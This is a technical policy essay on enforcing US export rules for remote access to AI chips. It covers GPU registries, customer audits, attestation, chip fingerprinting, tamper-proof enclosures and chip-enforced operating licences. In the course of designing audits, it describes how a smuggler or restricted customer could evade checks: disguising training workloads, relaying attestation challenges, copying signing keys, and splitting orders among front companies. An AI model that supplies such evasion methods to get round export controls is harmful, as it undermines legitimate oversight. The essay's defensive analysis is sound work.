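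Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so an exporter can't avoid it by not asking. BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide these records, the exporter has a red flag to resolve before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An exporter who ships without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later switch to restricted use would need one.

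The rule also covers indirect access. According to Katten, this includes access by customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, even if the customers aren't restricted themselves. For the example server, the registry would therefore have to record the data centre's customers and anyone those customers are working for.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. By that calculation, each H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 and the example server about 128,000, roughly 1 per cent of the threshold. To determine whether anybody needs a licence under § 744.24, a registry has to add up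 the GPUs that restricted customers can use across the site and any sites linked to it, because one server's record isn't enough.

A central registry could also show a customer's total computing power across providers, which no single provider can see. Suppose a restricted company rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers. Each provider supplies about 11.2 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but the company has about 33.6 million in total. As the law firms describe the rule, none of the three providers would need a licence under this section, though BIS would at least want to know about the total.

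The same rule abolished the Data Center Validated End User programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). To keep the programme's inventory and reporting duties, BIS would have to write them into individual licences or a new rule.

### What a provider can record

Even a company that only houses other people's servers should know who owns the GPUs, who has access to them and for what purpose, as Robson (2025), in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, advised a year before the rule. A registry could link these facts to each GPU's device identity key:

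| Fact | Who vouches for it | How an auditor can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's legal name | Provider | Compare it with the company register and the bank account that pays the bills |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Customer | Trace the owners through corporate filings |
| Party for whom the customer works | Customer | Read resale and model-training contracts; look for unexplained payments |
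| Contract | Provider and customer | Match its dates, price and number of GPUs to the invoices |
| Period of access | Provider | Compare job-scheduling logs with the times of network connections |
| GPU-hours and the most GPUs available at once | Provider | Compare bills and job logs with electricity use |
| Declared use | Customer | Inspect the software or the pattern of activity |

The provider may not have all of this information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle providers to information about their customers' customers. A provider may therefore have to renegotiate its contracts before it can register its GPUs properly.

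Billing records are a good place to start because they show who pays the provider. If a Singapore company rents 500 GPUs but a firm in Shenzhen pays for them, the auditor should ask why. If network records show connections from China by a customer whose staff are supposedly all in Singapore, the customer needs to explain them. A restricted customer could hide its location, though, by routing its traffic through a rented computer in Singapore. The network operator can see when data moves and how much, but encryption hides the content.

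Electricity is harder to hide. An H100 in an eight-GPU server draws up to 700 watts. Suppose a site has 1,000 of them and reports 300,000 hours of GPU use in a 30-day month, out of a possible 720,000. If an idle GPU draws 100 watts, the most that the GPUs should have consumed is

300,000 × 0.7 kW + 420,000 × 0.1 kW = 252,000 kWh.

If the meters show 400,000 kWh after the auditor subtracts cooling and other equipment, the GPUs must have been busy for at least 247,000 more hours than the provider reported. The provider may have used them itself or rerun a failed job for free, so the auditor should ask for the job logs before concluding anything.

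Malaysia may soon supply some of the data for this test. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. An auditor could use those figures to find unreported work but not to identify the customer, so a provider that reported the right number of hours under the wrong customer's name would pass the test.

### A program's hash doesn't reveal its purpose

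The GPU's signed report doesn't cover the customer's program. But when a customer starts a protected virtual machine, an AMD or Intel CPU can sign a report that includes a hash of the software loaded into the virtual machine.

A registry that has a list of known hashes can recognise the software. It can't tell what the customer is doing with it. Take a program that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, and suppose a restricted customer with access to 1,000 GPUs runs it twice:

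| | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | Next-item predictor | The same |
| Hash in the CPU's report | X | X |
| Training data | Shoppers' past purchases | Text from books and websites |
| Result | Product recommendations | A language model that writes text |
| Licence under § 744.24 | Perhaps exempt | Required |

The exemption for recommender systems doesn't cover systems that incorporate generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), so the second job isn't exempt. A lawyer might also question whether the first job is exempt, since the same program can generate text, but the hash wouldn't be enough to decide that.

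The customer could add a hash of the training data. AMD and Intel both let software in the virtual machine put 64 bytes of its choice into the signed report. That is enough for one hash that combines the registry's nonce, the data's hash and the customer's public key. The two jobs would then produce different reports, but a verifier would learn only that the data differed, unless an auditor had already examined both files. The customer's key would show that its holder took part in the exchange, but not whether the customer shared the results with anyone else.

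The hash may not cover the training program. On an AMD CPU, it covers what is in the virtual machine's memory at the start, usually the start-up firmware and perhaps the operating system. If the machine later loads a program from disk, the hash is evidence of which program ran only if the measured software checks the program before running it. Intel's TDX also has registers in which software can record what it loads later, but someone has to set up the virtual machine to use them.

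A hash is much better evidence of end use when the program limits what the customer can do with it. Suppose an auditor reviews a recommender system that contains one fixed model, accepts only lists of products and can't load anything else. If the measured software enforces those limits, a fresh report with the right hash is good evidence that the virtual machine is running that system. The registry could accept such reports as support for the recommender exemption. This approach works poorly for training programs because customers constantly need to change the data and settings.

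The customer also has to cooperate, because the provider can't look inside a protected virtual machine to check what the customer declared. A customer who rents an ordinary machine has no protected virtual machine to report on. The provider can require these reports by contract, though it would probably lose some customers.

### Patterns of activity

An auditor without access to the software can still look at how heavily the GPUs are used and how much data they exchange. In a large training run, hundreds or thousands of GPUs usually run in sync for days or weeks, and their power use rises and falls together. GPUs used to answer users' questions tend to be busier at some times of day than others and exchange less data between servers. The auditor needs frequent readings for each server or rack to see these patterns, because a monthly electricity bill for the whole building gives only the total.

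An auditor could use power and utilisation data from NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence to question a customer's declared use. For example, if a customer said it was running a chatbot but its 400 GPUs ran in sync at full power for three weeks, it was probably training a model.

However, the distinction between training and running a model has little direct effect under the new rule, because BIS is concerned about both. The exemption depends on whether the system is a recommender, but the two jobs in the table could look almost the same from outside. They use the same program on the same hardware, and the GPUs do similar arithmetic whether the numbers represent shoes or words.

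Even an accurate classifier would produce many false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 jobs in a month, of which ten are undeclared training runs, and software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the undeclared runs and about 50 honest jobs, so more than four out of five flags would be wrong. The auditor could use the flags to decide which contracts to read first, but BIS shouldn't refuse a licence because of a flag.

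The 95 per cent accuracy in this example is also optimistic if the customer is trying to cheat. A customer can slow the GPUs down, pause them at irregular intervals or add pointless work to change the pattern. These tricks waste computing power, so a very large training run would be more expensive to disguise than a small one. Before relying on any published accuracy, a registry should check whether the test included customers who disguised their work, and whether the software was trained on data from the same models and hardware.

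### One GPU with three customers

Suppose the example server is one of 125 at a site with 1,000 H100s. In April 2027, GPU 1 works for three customers in turn. The end-user part of its record could look like this:

| Field | Customer A | Customer B | Customer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Malaysian bank | Singapore online shop | Indonesian AI contractor |
| Ultimate parent's headquarters | Malaysia | China | Indonesia |
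| Works for | Itself | Itself | A Chinese software company |
| Contract | 2027-014 | 2027-019 | 2027-022 |
| Period | 1–10 April | 11–20 April | 21–30 April |
| Hours rented on GPU 1 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Most GPUs available at once | 8 | 500 | 400 |
| Declared use | Fraud detection | Product recommendations | Training a language model |
| Class | Unrestricted | Restricted | Restricted through its client |

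A registry that stored only each customer's name and country would show a bank, a Singapore shop and an Indonesian contractor, none of them restricted. A "parent company" field would reveal the problem with B, and a "works for" field would reveal the problem with C. The "works for" field is the easiest to falsify, because C can leave out its client.

Whether the data centre needs a licence depends on how BIS adds up the computing power. B has access to about 8 million TPP and C to about 6.4 million, so neither exceeds 12 million alone. Their combined total is 14.4 million, but they never have access to that much at the same moment. If B's system qualifies as a recommender, only C's share may count.

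Descriptions of the rule leave unclear whether GPUs are counted separately for each company or together across companies. National Law Review refers to access for "a company", which suggests separate counts, while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" and advises operators with several sites to consider separating restricted customers from the rest. The provider should ask BIS, and the registry should store each customer's dates and number of GPUs so that it can calculate the total either way.

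The registry should store each contract once and link it to the keys of the GPUs that served it, because otherwise B's details would appear in 500 records. Some services don't fit this layout. For example, thousands of people may use a chatbot on GPU 1 in the same hour. The record should name the company that runs the chatbot, and that company should keep its own totals for restricted business customers.

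### What providers could disclose instead

A full customer record is commercially sensitive because a rival who read it could see how many GPUs B had rented and when C's next model might be ready. The rule increases the risk because it requires exporters to collect information about the data centre's customers, and an exporter may sell to those customers' competitors or compete with the data centre itself.

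A provider could keep the names and report a signed total for each class of customer. For the restricted customers in April, it would report

500 × 240 + 400 × 240 = 216,000 GPU-hours.

This total is useful for spotting trends, but BIS couldn't use it to enforce the threshold. A total of 216,000 GPU-hours could come from 300 GPUs running all month, which is well below the threshold, or from 900 GPUs that one restricted company used for ten days, which is about 14.4 million TPP and above the threshold. The provider should also report the largest number of GPUs that restricted customers could use at once, and the largest number available to any one of them.

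The totals also have to be open to checking later:

1. The provider writes one line for each contract, adds a random number to each line so that nobody can guess its content, and hashes the complete list.
2. It signs the totals and the hash and sends them to the registry, but keeps the list.
3. An independent auditor visits, confirms that the list matches the hash, and checks the totals and a selection of contracts against billing, network and power records.
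4. If BIS opens an investigation, the provider has to produce the same list.

The hash prevents the provider from rewriting the list, but it doesn't show that the list was accurate to begin with. A dishonest provider would most likely put a restricted customer in the unrestricted class, so the auditor should concentrate on that class, especially its largest contracts. At a site with 1,000 H100s, only one customer at a time can have more than 750, so checking that customer's owners and clients thoroughly would be manageable. The auditor should also look for smaller customers that share an address, an owner or a bank account, since a restricted company could divide its order among them.

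BIS would still need the names of restricted customers when a provider applies for a licence, and it would need reports from providers that use the recommender exemption. It has less need for the name of an unrestricted customer, such as a bank. A reasonable arrangement would give BIS named records for restricted customers and audited totals for everyone else. The exporter could receive the auditor's statement instead of the customer list. But BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, so the exporter should get BIS's agreement first. Otherwise, the missing names might look like a refusal to answer. A chip that counted its own hours of use would reduce reliance on the provider's figures, but the count wouldn't identify the customer.

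Providers have another reason to withhold their older records. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that BIS maintains its 2023 rule already prohibited supplying chips abroad to serve Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable. A provider that gave the registry its 2025 customer list could be giving BIS evidence against itself. The registry would probably get more honest entries if it covered only use after 19 November 2026 and left earlier years to investigators.

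The rule may not last in its present form. BIS had advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers, the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. A court might agree that it did, or BIS might change the threshold after reading the comments. The registry should therefore store the date of the rule behind each decision about whether a use needs a licence, as it should for a GPU's performance class.

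## What would need new hardware

The eight GPUs in the example server can prove what they are, but they can't give a registry a signed count of their working hours or refuse to run without a licence. A firmware update might add some of these abilities, while others would require NVIDIA to redesign the chip. A registry can sort the missing facts with three rules:

1. A record is enough if somebody outside the chip can know the fact and has a reason to report it honestly.
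2. Software or firmware is enough if the chip's existing key can sign the evidence.
3. The registry needs new hardware if the chip has to sense the fact itself, enforce it, or withstand an owner who can open it.

| Fact | What is enough | What new hardware would add |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and performance class | Record, from the maker's product list and the export rules | Very little |
| Individual Intel CPU | Record, with Intel's help | A signed identity for each CPU |
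| Firmware state | Existing signed reports | Protection against a copied key |
| Owner | Record, signed by buyer and seller | An owner field that travels with the chip |
| Operator | Record | Nothing |
| End user | Record, with audits and software checks | Nothing |
| End use | Record for the declared use; software for a program that can do only one thing | A usage meter, or a processor that inspects the work |
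| Location | Firmware, through a latency check | Protection against a copied key |
| Export licence | Record, because BIS issued it | Enforcement of its terms |
| In service or lost | Record, with regular signed reports | Nothing, since a chip without power can't report |

An owner who plans to sell to a smuggler has no reason to report honestly, which makes every record in the table less reliable. But new hardware wouldn't help verify the owner's name, because ownership is a legal fact that no sensor can detect.

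### Proving that chips share a machine

Suppose the data centre claims that its GPUs run only a recommender system, and supplies a CPU report with the right software hash and eight valid GPU reports. If the GPUs are in another server, the CPU report is no evidence of what they are doing.

Intel's *GPU remote attestation with Intel Trust Authority* (2026) describes an online service that verifies an Intel CPU and NVIDIA GPUs together. Intel calls this composite attestation, and it has four steps:

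1. Software on the server collects a signed report from the CPU's protected virtual machine. Separately, it collects a report and certificate chain for each GPU from NVIDIA's driver. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.
2. Intel checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service.
3. NVIDIA returns a signed result with an overall verdict and separate claims for each GPU.
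4. Intel checks NVIDIA's signature, puts NVIDIA's result inside its own and signs the whole.

Intel's signature covers both results, so nobody can replace the GPU result afterwards, but it doesn't show that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine. Intel's description even allows for a GPU on a remote server, provided that NVIDIA's driver runs there too. If the data centre had sold GPU 8, the buyer could answer the nonce and the data centre could submit that answer as the eighth entry. The label "GPU-7" in the result wouldn't reveal this, because it gives only the entry's position in a list that starts at zero.

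The GPU and the protected virtual machine also exchange keys and set up an encrypted channel. A registry could use this channel as a stronger link if it recognised the software in the virtual machine and knew that the software submitted reports only from GPUs on such a channel. The registry would then know that the chips were working together. An operator could in principle run the connection between two buildings, though the GPU would probably become very slow.

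Registries should also allow for outages. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no result, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. The registry should retry before recording a failure by the operator.

The optional claim that lists each GPU's connections to switches could help show which GPUs are together. If all eight GPUs list the same switches, they are probably in one server. The claim doesn't cover the CPUs.

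NVIDIA is working on the same problem for whole racks. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into one system. In a conference talk abstract, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) describe the challenge of verifying dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches "as a unified trusted system". They also list binding separate components, to prevent relay and substitution, among the difficulties NVIDIA has met. Until NVIDIA documents how it binds the parts of a rack, a registry shouldn't treat a rack that passes verification as proof that all its chips are in one place.

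Firmware could supply part of the link. The CPU and GPU could challenge each other at start-up over the server's own wiring, and each could include the other's identity in its signed report. But someone could still forward those challenges to a chip elsewhere. To rule that out, the chips would have to time each other's answers in nanoseconds, because a signal travels about 20 cm through a cable in one nanosecond. Designers would probably have to build this timer into the connection.

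### When the owner can open the chip

A dishonest owner can answer challenges from the declared location even when the GPU is elsewhere, either by relaying the challenges to the GPU or by copying its private key into a small computer left at that location.

| Check | Relay to the real GPU | Copied key |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh nonce | Not detected | Not detected |
| Latency check from nearby | Detected if the GPU is far enough away | Not detected |
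| Inspector cuts the network | Detected | Not detected |
| Inspector opens the case | Detected if no GPU is inside | Detected if no GPU is inside |

A copied key therefore defeats every remote check in the table. In 2025, academic researchers showed that they could extract attestation keys from server CPUs in their possession. AMD and Intel both consider such physical attacks out of scope for their confidential-computing products. NVIDIA's confidential mode isn't designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access either, according to an August 2025 NVIDIA white paper cited by Tee and Happel.

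This is a reasonable limit for a product that protects cloud customers, since a cloud company has little to gain from cutting open its own chips. An export registry has to guard against the chips' owner, who can take them to a laboratory.

Copying keys still takes much more work than moving stickers. Each GPU has its own key, so a smuggler with 1,000 GPUs would have to extract 1,000 keys and leave the GPUs in working order. Whether this is profitable depends on the extraction cost per chip and the number of chips ruined, and nobody has published those figures for the H100. One copied CPU key could damage end-use records more widely, because its holder could sign a report with any software hash. The registry should therefore accept a server's CPU reports only from the CPUs on record for that server, which would at least confine the damage to one machine.

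#### Enclosures and built-in fingerprints

One defence is to destroy the key when somebody tries to reach it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing the GPU, its memory and an additional processor inside an enclosure that detects tampering. An attempt to open it would wipe the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. It could also permanently disable the GPU by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

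A sealed GPU with a wiped key could still calculate, but it couldn't prove its identity. That is usually enough for the registry, because a GPU that stops responding prompts an investigation, whereas the registry's records would show nothing wrong if the key had been copied.

Chip designers can also avoid storing a readable key in fuses by using a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences, such as variations in how fast signals pass through its gates. Even the maker can't choose or predict these differences. According to *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the circuit generates the key only while it has power, which reduces the risk of probing.

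The same paper warns that heat, changes in voltage and ageing can flip some of the bits. A signing key has to be exactly right, so the maker normally stores data at the factory that the chip uses to correct errors and rebuild the same key each time. A PUF also needs suitable circuits, and NVIDIA can't add those to an H100 it has already sold. Even a perfect PUF wouldn't prevent a relay, because the real GPU would still answer.

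### Fingerprinting an existing GPU

Software can measure some manufacturing differences between chips without a special circuit. *CPU-Auth* (2026) describes these hardware fingerprints as inherently less secure than a dedicated security component, but far cheaper and easier to use at scale. A registry might use them alongside the key, so a smuggler would have to fake both.

Tee and Happel tested a fingerprint on 24 rented H200s. Their program starts many threads, small tasks that run in parallel across the GPU, and makes them race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the threads reach the counter varies slightly from one GPU to another. A seed number sets which threads take part and how long each one waits. The registry would record each GPU's results for many seeds before sale, then send a different seed with every challenge so the owner couldn't replay an old answer.

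The researchers ran two seeds ten times on each GPU, which gave 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs for registration and two for testing. A single test run matched the correct GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, the rate was 100 per cent, and the lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval was 98.5 per cent.

That is a promising result for a small trial, but the test only picked the closest match among 24 registered GPUs, and even an unregistered replacement would have a closest match. A registry would need a cut-off for rejecting poor matches and an estimate of how often it would wrongly reject registered GPUs. Tee and Happel also say that someone still needs to test more GPUs and check whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes.

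Daily challenges for five years would need 1,825 seeds. With eight runs per seed and about 2.9 seconds per run, registering each GPU before export would take nearly 12 hours. Weekly challenges would reduce this to less than two hours.

The program's running time is a harder problem if the registry wants to use the fingerprint in a latency check. A signal's round trip from Singapore to Guangzhou takes only 23 milliseconds longer than one to Kuala Lumpur. An operator who made the 2.9-second program run 0.8 per cent faster could therefore hide a move from Kuala Lumpur to Guangzhou. Tee and Happel mention overclocking, or running a chip above its normal speed, as one way to gain time. Unless someone designs a much shorter program with a very steady running time, the fingerprint can help establish which GPU answered but not how far away it was.

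Other fingerprinting studies have similar gaps:

| Work | Hardware | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) | Two L40s | Patterns of memory delay separated them every time | Two GPUs, with different drivers |
| *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* | An RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000 | Pattern almost unchanged under heavy load | Two different products |
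| *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) | GPUs of different models | Small rounding differences reveal the model | Can't distinguish two GPUs of one model |

The L40 result is the most relevant to a registry. The average delay was almost identical on the two GPUs, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across their processing units differed clearly. NVIDIA enables 142 of the 144 units on each L40, and the paper suggests that the pattern depends partly on which two are disabled.

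Software fingerprints might also help with older GPUs such as the A100, which can't sign a suitable report. An inspector would have to record the fingerprints on site, since these GPUs have already left the factory. A fingerprint could replace a sticker as the link between a GPU and its record, if further tests show that fingerprints stay stable for years.

### Meters, owner fields and operating licences

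A usage meter would let the registry check a provider's bills. The eight GPUs can run for at most 5,760 GPU-hours in total in a 30-day month. If their signed counters rose by 4,900 GPU-hours and the provider reported 3,000, an auditor would ask about the unreported 1,900.

New firmware might be able to keep a simple count on an H100 and sign it with the existing key. The count would have to be stored in memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't reset. NVIDIA's public documentation suggests that the H100 has protected memory of this kind, but outsiders would need to test whether it can handle frequent updates.

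Determining what the GPU was working on would take more than a counter. The enclosure proposal would add a chip, called a guarantee processor, between the GPU and everything else, with access to all the data and instructions passing between them. *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the idea, suggests that the processor could analyse planned calculations and check them against a limit on the total number of operations. In principle, the processor could also distinguish shopping data from text, but someone would first have to turn the exemption for recommender systems into a reliable program.

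*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adding such a processor to GPUs that customers already have. A technician could replace the server's network card or management controller with a version that does the checking. This would be faster than waiting for a new GPU and would depend less on NVIDIA. But an added part might be easier for an attacker to separate from the GPU, so the technician might also have to install a secure enclosure.

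An owner field would store the current owner's public key inside the GPU. To sell the GPU, the owner would sign a message containing the buyer's key, and the GPU would check the signature before replacing the stored key. Firmware could probably do this if the GPU had enough protected memory. A new chip could make the field harder to alter, for example by recording each transfer in permanent fuses.

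The field would help a buyer in a remote warehouse check whether a GPU was stolen. It would add little for BIS, which can already require both parties to sign in a registry. A front company could hold the owner's key as easily as it could sign a form. If an honest owner lost the key, someone would need the power to replace it and would become a target for bribery and theft.

#### A licence that the chip checks

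An operating licence would limit what a GPU can do until somebody renews its permission. It is separate from the export licence that BIS gives the seller. A firmware version for the example server could work like this:

1. BIS signs a file that contains the GPU's identity and an allowance of 800 working hours, slightly more than a month.
2. The data centre copies the file to the server. The GPU doesn't need an internet connection.
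3. The GPU checks the signature and reduces the allowance as it works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the GPU refuses new work until it receives another file.

An allowance in hours avoids the need for a clock, which an owner might be able to set back. The firmware also has to prevent the owner from going back to an older version that lacks the check. The H100 appears to have the necessary features, so engineers might be able to deliver an early version within about a year.

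In January 2024, CNAS recommended a staged approach along these lines. Early firmware could link a GPU's operating licence to the terms of its export licence, as an extra precaution for shipments to places with a high risk of diversion. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, which need different levels of security. Firmware might be enough for a Malaysian company that intends to follow the law, but it would be a poor defence against a state willing to open the GPUs.

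Firmware makes the decision in one place, so an attacker needs to defeat it only once. A redesigned chip could contain thousands of small circuits that each checked the licence and blocked an essential operation if it was invalid. An attacker would then have to disable most of them without ruining the GPU.

Updating GPUs that have already left the United States depends on their owners, who have to install the new firmware. BIS could require the update before approving another purchase, and the signed report would show which firmware was running.

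Bill Foster, the Chip Security Act's co-sponsor, plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have an operating licence, verified before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

If "connect" means only joining a network, someone could still use a GPU without the licence in an isolated server. Lau and colleagues report that Foster's party won majorities in both houses in November 2026. The bill may therefore get a hearing, but it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

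The Chip Security Act could eventually lead to new hardware. The House Rules Committee's draft of July 2025 would give Commerce a year to study improvements to chip security mechanisms, including their cost, their effect on performance and any vulnerabilities they might introduce. The study would also estimate how much someone would have to spend to defeat each method on a large scale, a figure that is missing for copied keys. Commerce could then require suitable improvements within another two years. If the final Act kept that schedule and became law in late December 2026, Commerce could impose the requirement as late as December 2029.

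### How long replacement would take

Suppose every new AI chip had stronger key protection from January 2030 and nobody retired an old one. If the world's installed computing power grew by a factor *g* each year, the new chips would provide a share of 1 − 1/*gᵗ* after *t* years.

| Annual growth | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 33% | 56% | 70% |
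| 100 per cent | 50% | 75% | 88% |

On these assumptions, new chips would account for most of the computing power by the end of 2031, or sooner if old chips are retired. Slower growth would delay this. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that exponential growth may not continue past 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

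The percentages can also be too reassuring. If nobody retires the old chips, they can do as much work in 2033 as they could in 2029, and a developer who collected enough of them could still train any model that was possible in 2029. The registry would therefore have to keep tracking old chips long after they had become a small share of the total.

These features would be available only once a new chip design is ready. Engineers usually need several years to take a new chip from specification to large-scale production, so a feature that Congress requires in 2027 is unlikely to appear in most new GPUs in 2028. A retrofit or firmware update could arrive sooner but would provide weaker protection.

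### The case against features that can stop a chip

NVIDIA argues that a kill switch would be a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors (Taipei Times, 2025). This concern is valid for any system that lets one party stop thousands of GPUs. Someone who stole the key for signing operating licences could give smugglers unlimited permission, and someone who blocked renewals could eventually shut down honest data centres.

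Supporters of tracking have responded, but mostly about location. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that software experts told Reuters NVIDIA could verify a chip's location without weakening its security. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, says chips already transmit data about temperature and power use, so location software would require little technical change. Neither argument covers an operating licence, which has to be able to stop the chip.

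Designers can reduce that risk by using signed files instead of a remote command, so that an attacker on the internet has no "off" message to send. They can also divide the signing key among several organisations, so that a thief would have to break into more than one. Even with both measures, an attacker could exploit a single serious bug in the new firmware.

Foreign buyers may object even if the engineering is good. A data centre operator in Malaysia might worry that a future US government would withhold renewals during a trade dispute. The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act took some account of competition by requiring Commerce to compare US and foreign chips every year and allowing it to waive requirements in some circumstances.

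CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence from some overseas cloud companies. That decision suggests that NVIDIA now considers the loss of trust from location checks tolerable. Its customers would have to accept much more under operating licences. Putting firmware under multilateral control, as the 2024 memo proposes, could help because no single government could then change the rules. But the governments would have to agree on every update, including urgent security fixes.

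In December 2024, CNAS cited Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as an example of hardware that protects its owner while blocking unauthorised software. Buyers accept it partly because Apple built it for their benefit. It would be harder to convince GPU owners that an export licence inside the chip benefits them, although protection against theft might persuade some.

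The risk of accidental shutdown is the easiest objection to weaken. Suppose each operating licence lasts for 30 days of continuous work and BIS renews it every seven days. Even if BIS's system failed just before a renewal, the GPUs could run for another 23 days. But a smuggler could also use a stolen GPU for up to 30 days. If the licence ran out, the GPU could slow down before it stopped, giving an honest operator time to call for help.

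The tamper response needs similar caution. If false alarms disabled one GPU a year at a site with 1,000 GPUs, that would compare with about four or five the site would replace anyway. Wiping the key would be a better default than blowing the fuses, because NVIDIA might then be able to inspect the GPU and give it a new identity.

An operating licence should not depend on a GPU passing the firmware check. If licences had required this, NVIDIA's memory-repair fault would have caused a routine repair to shut down GPUs that no one had tampered with.
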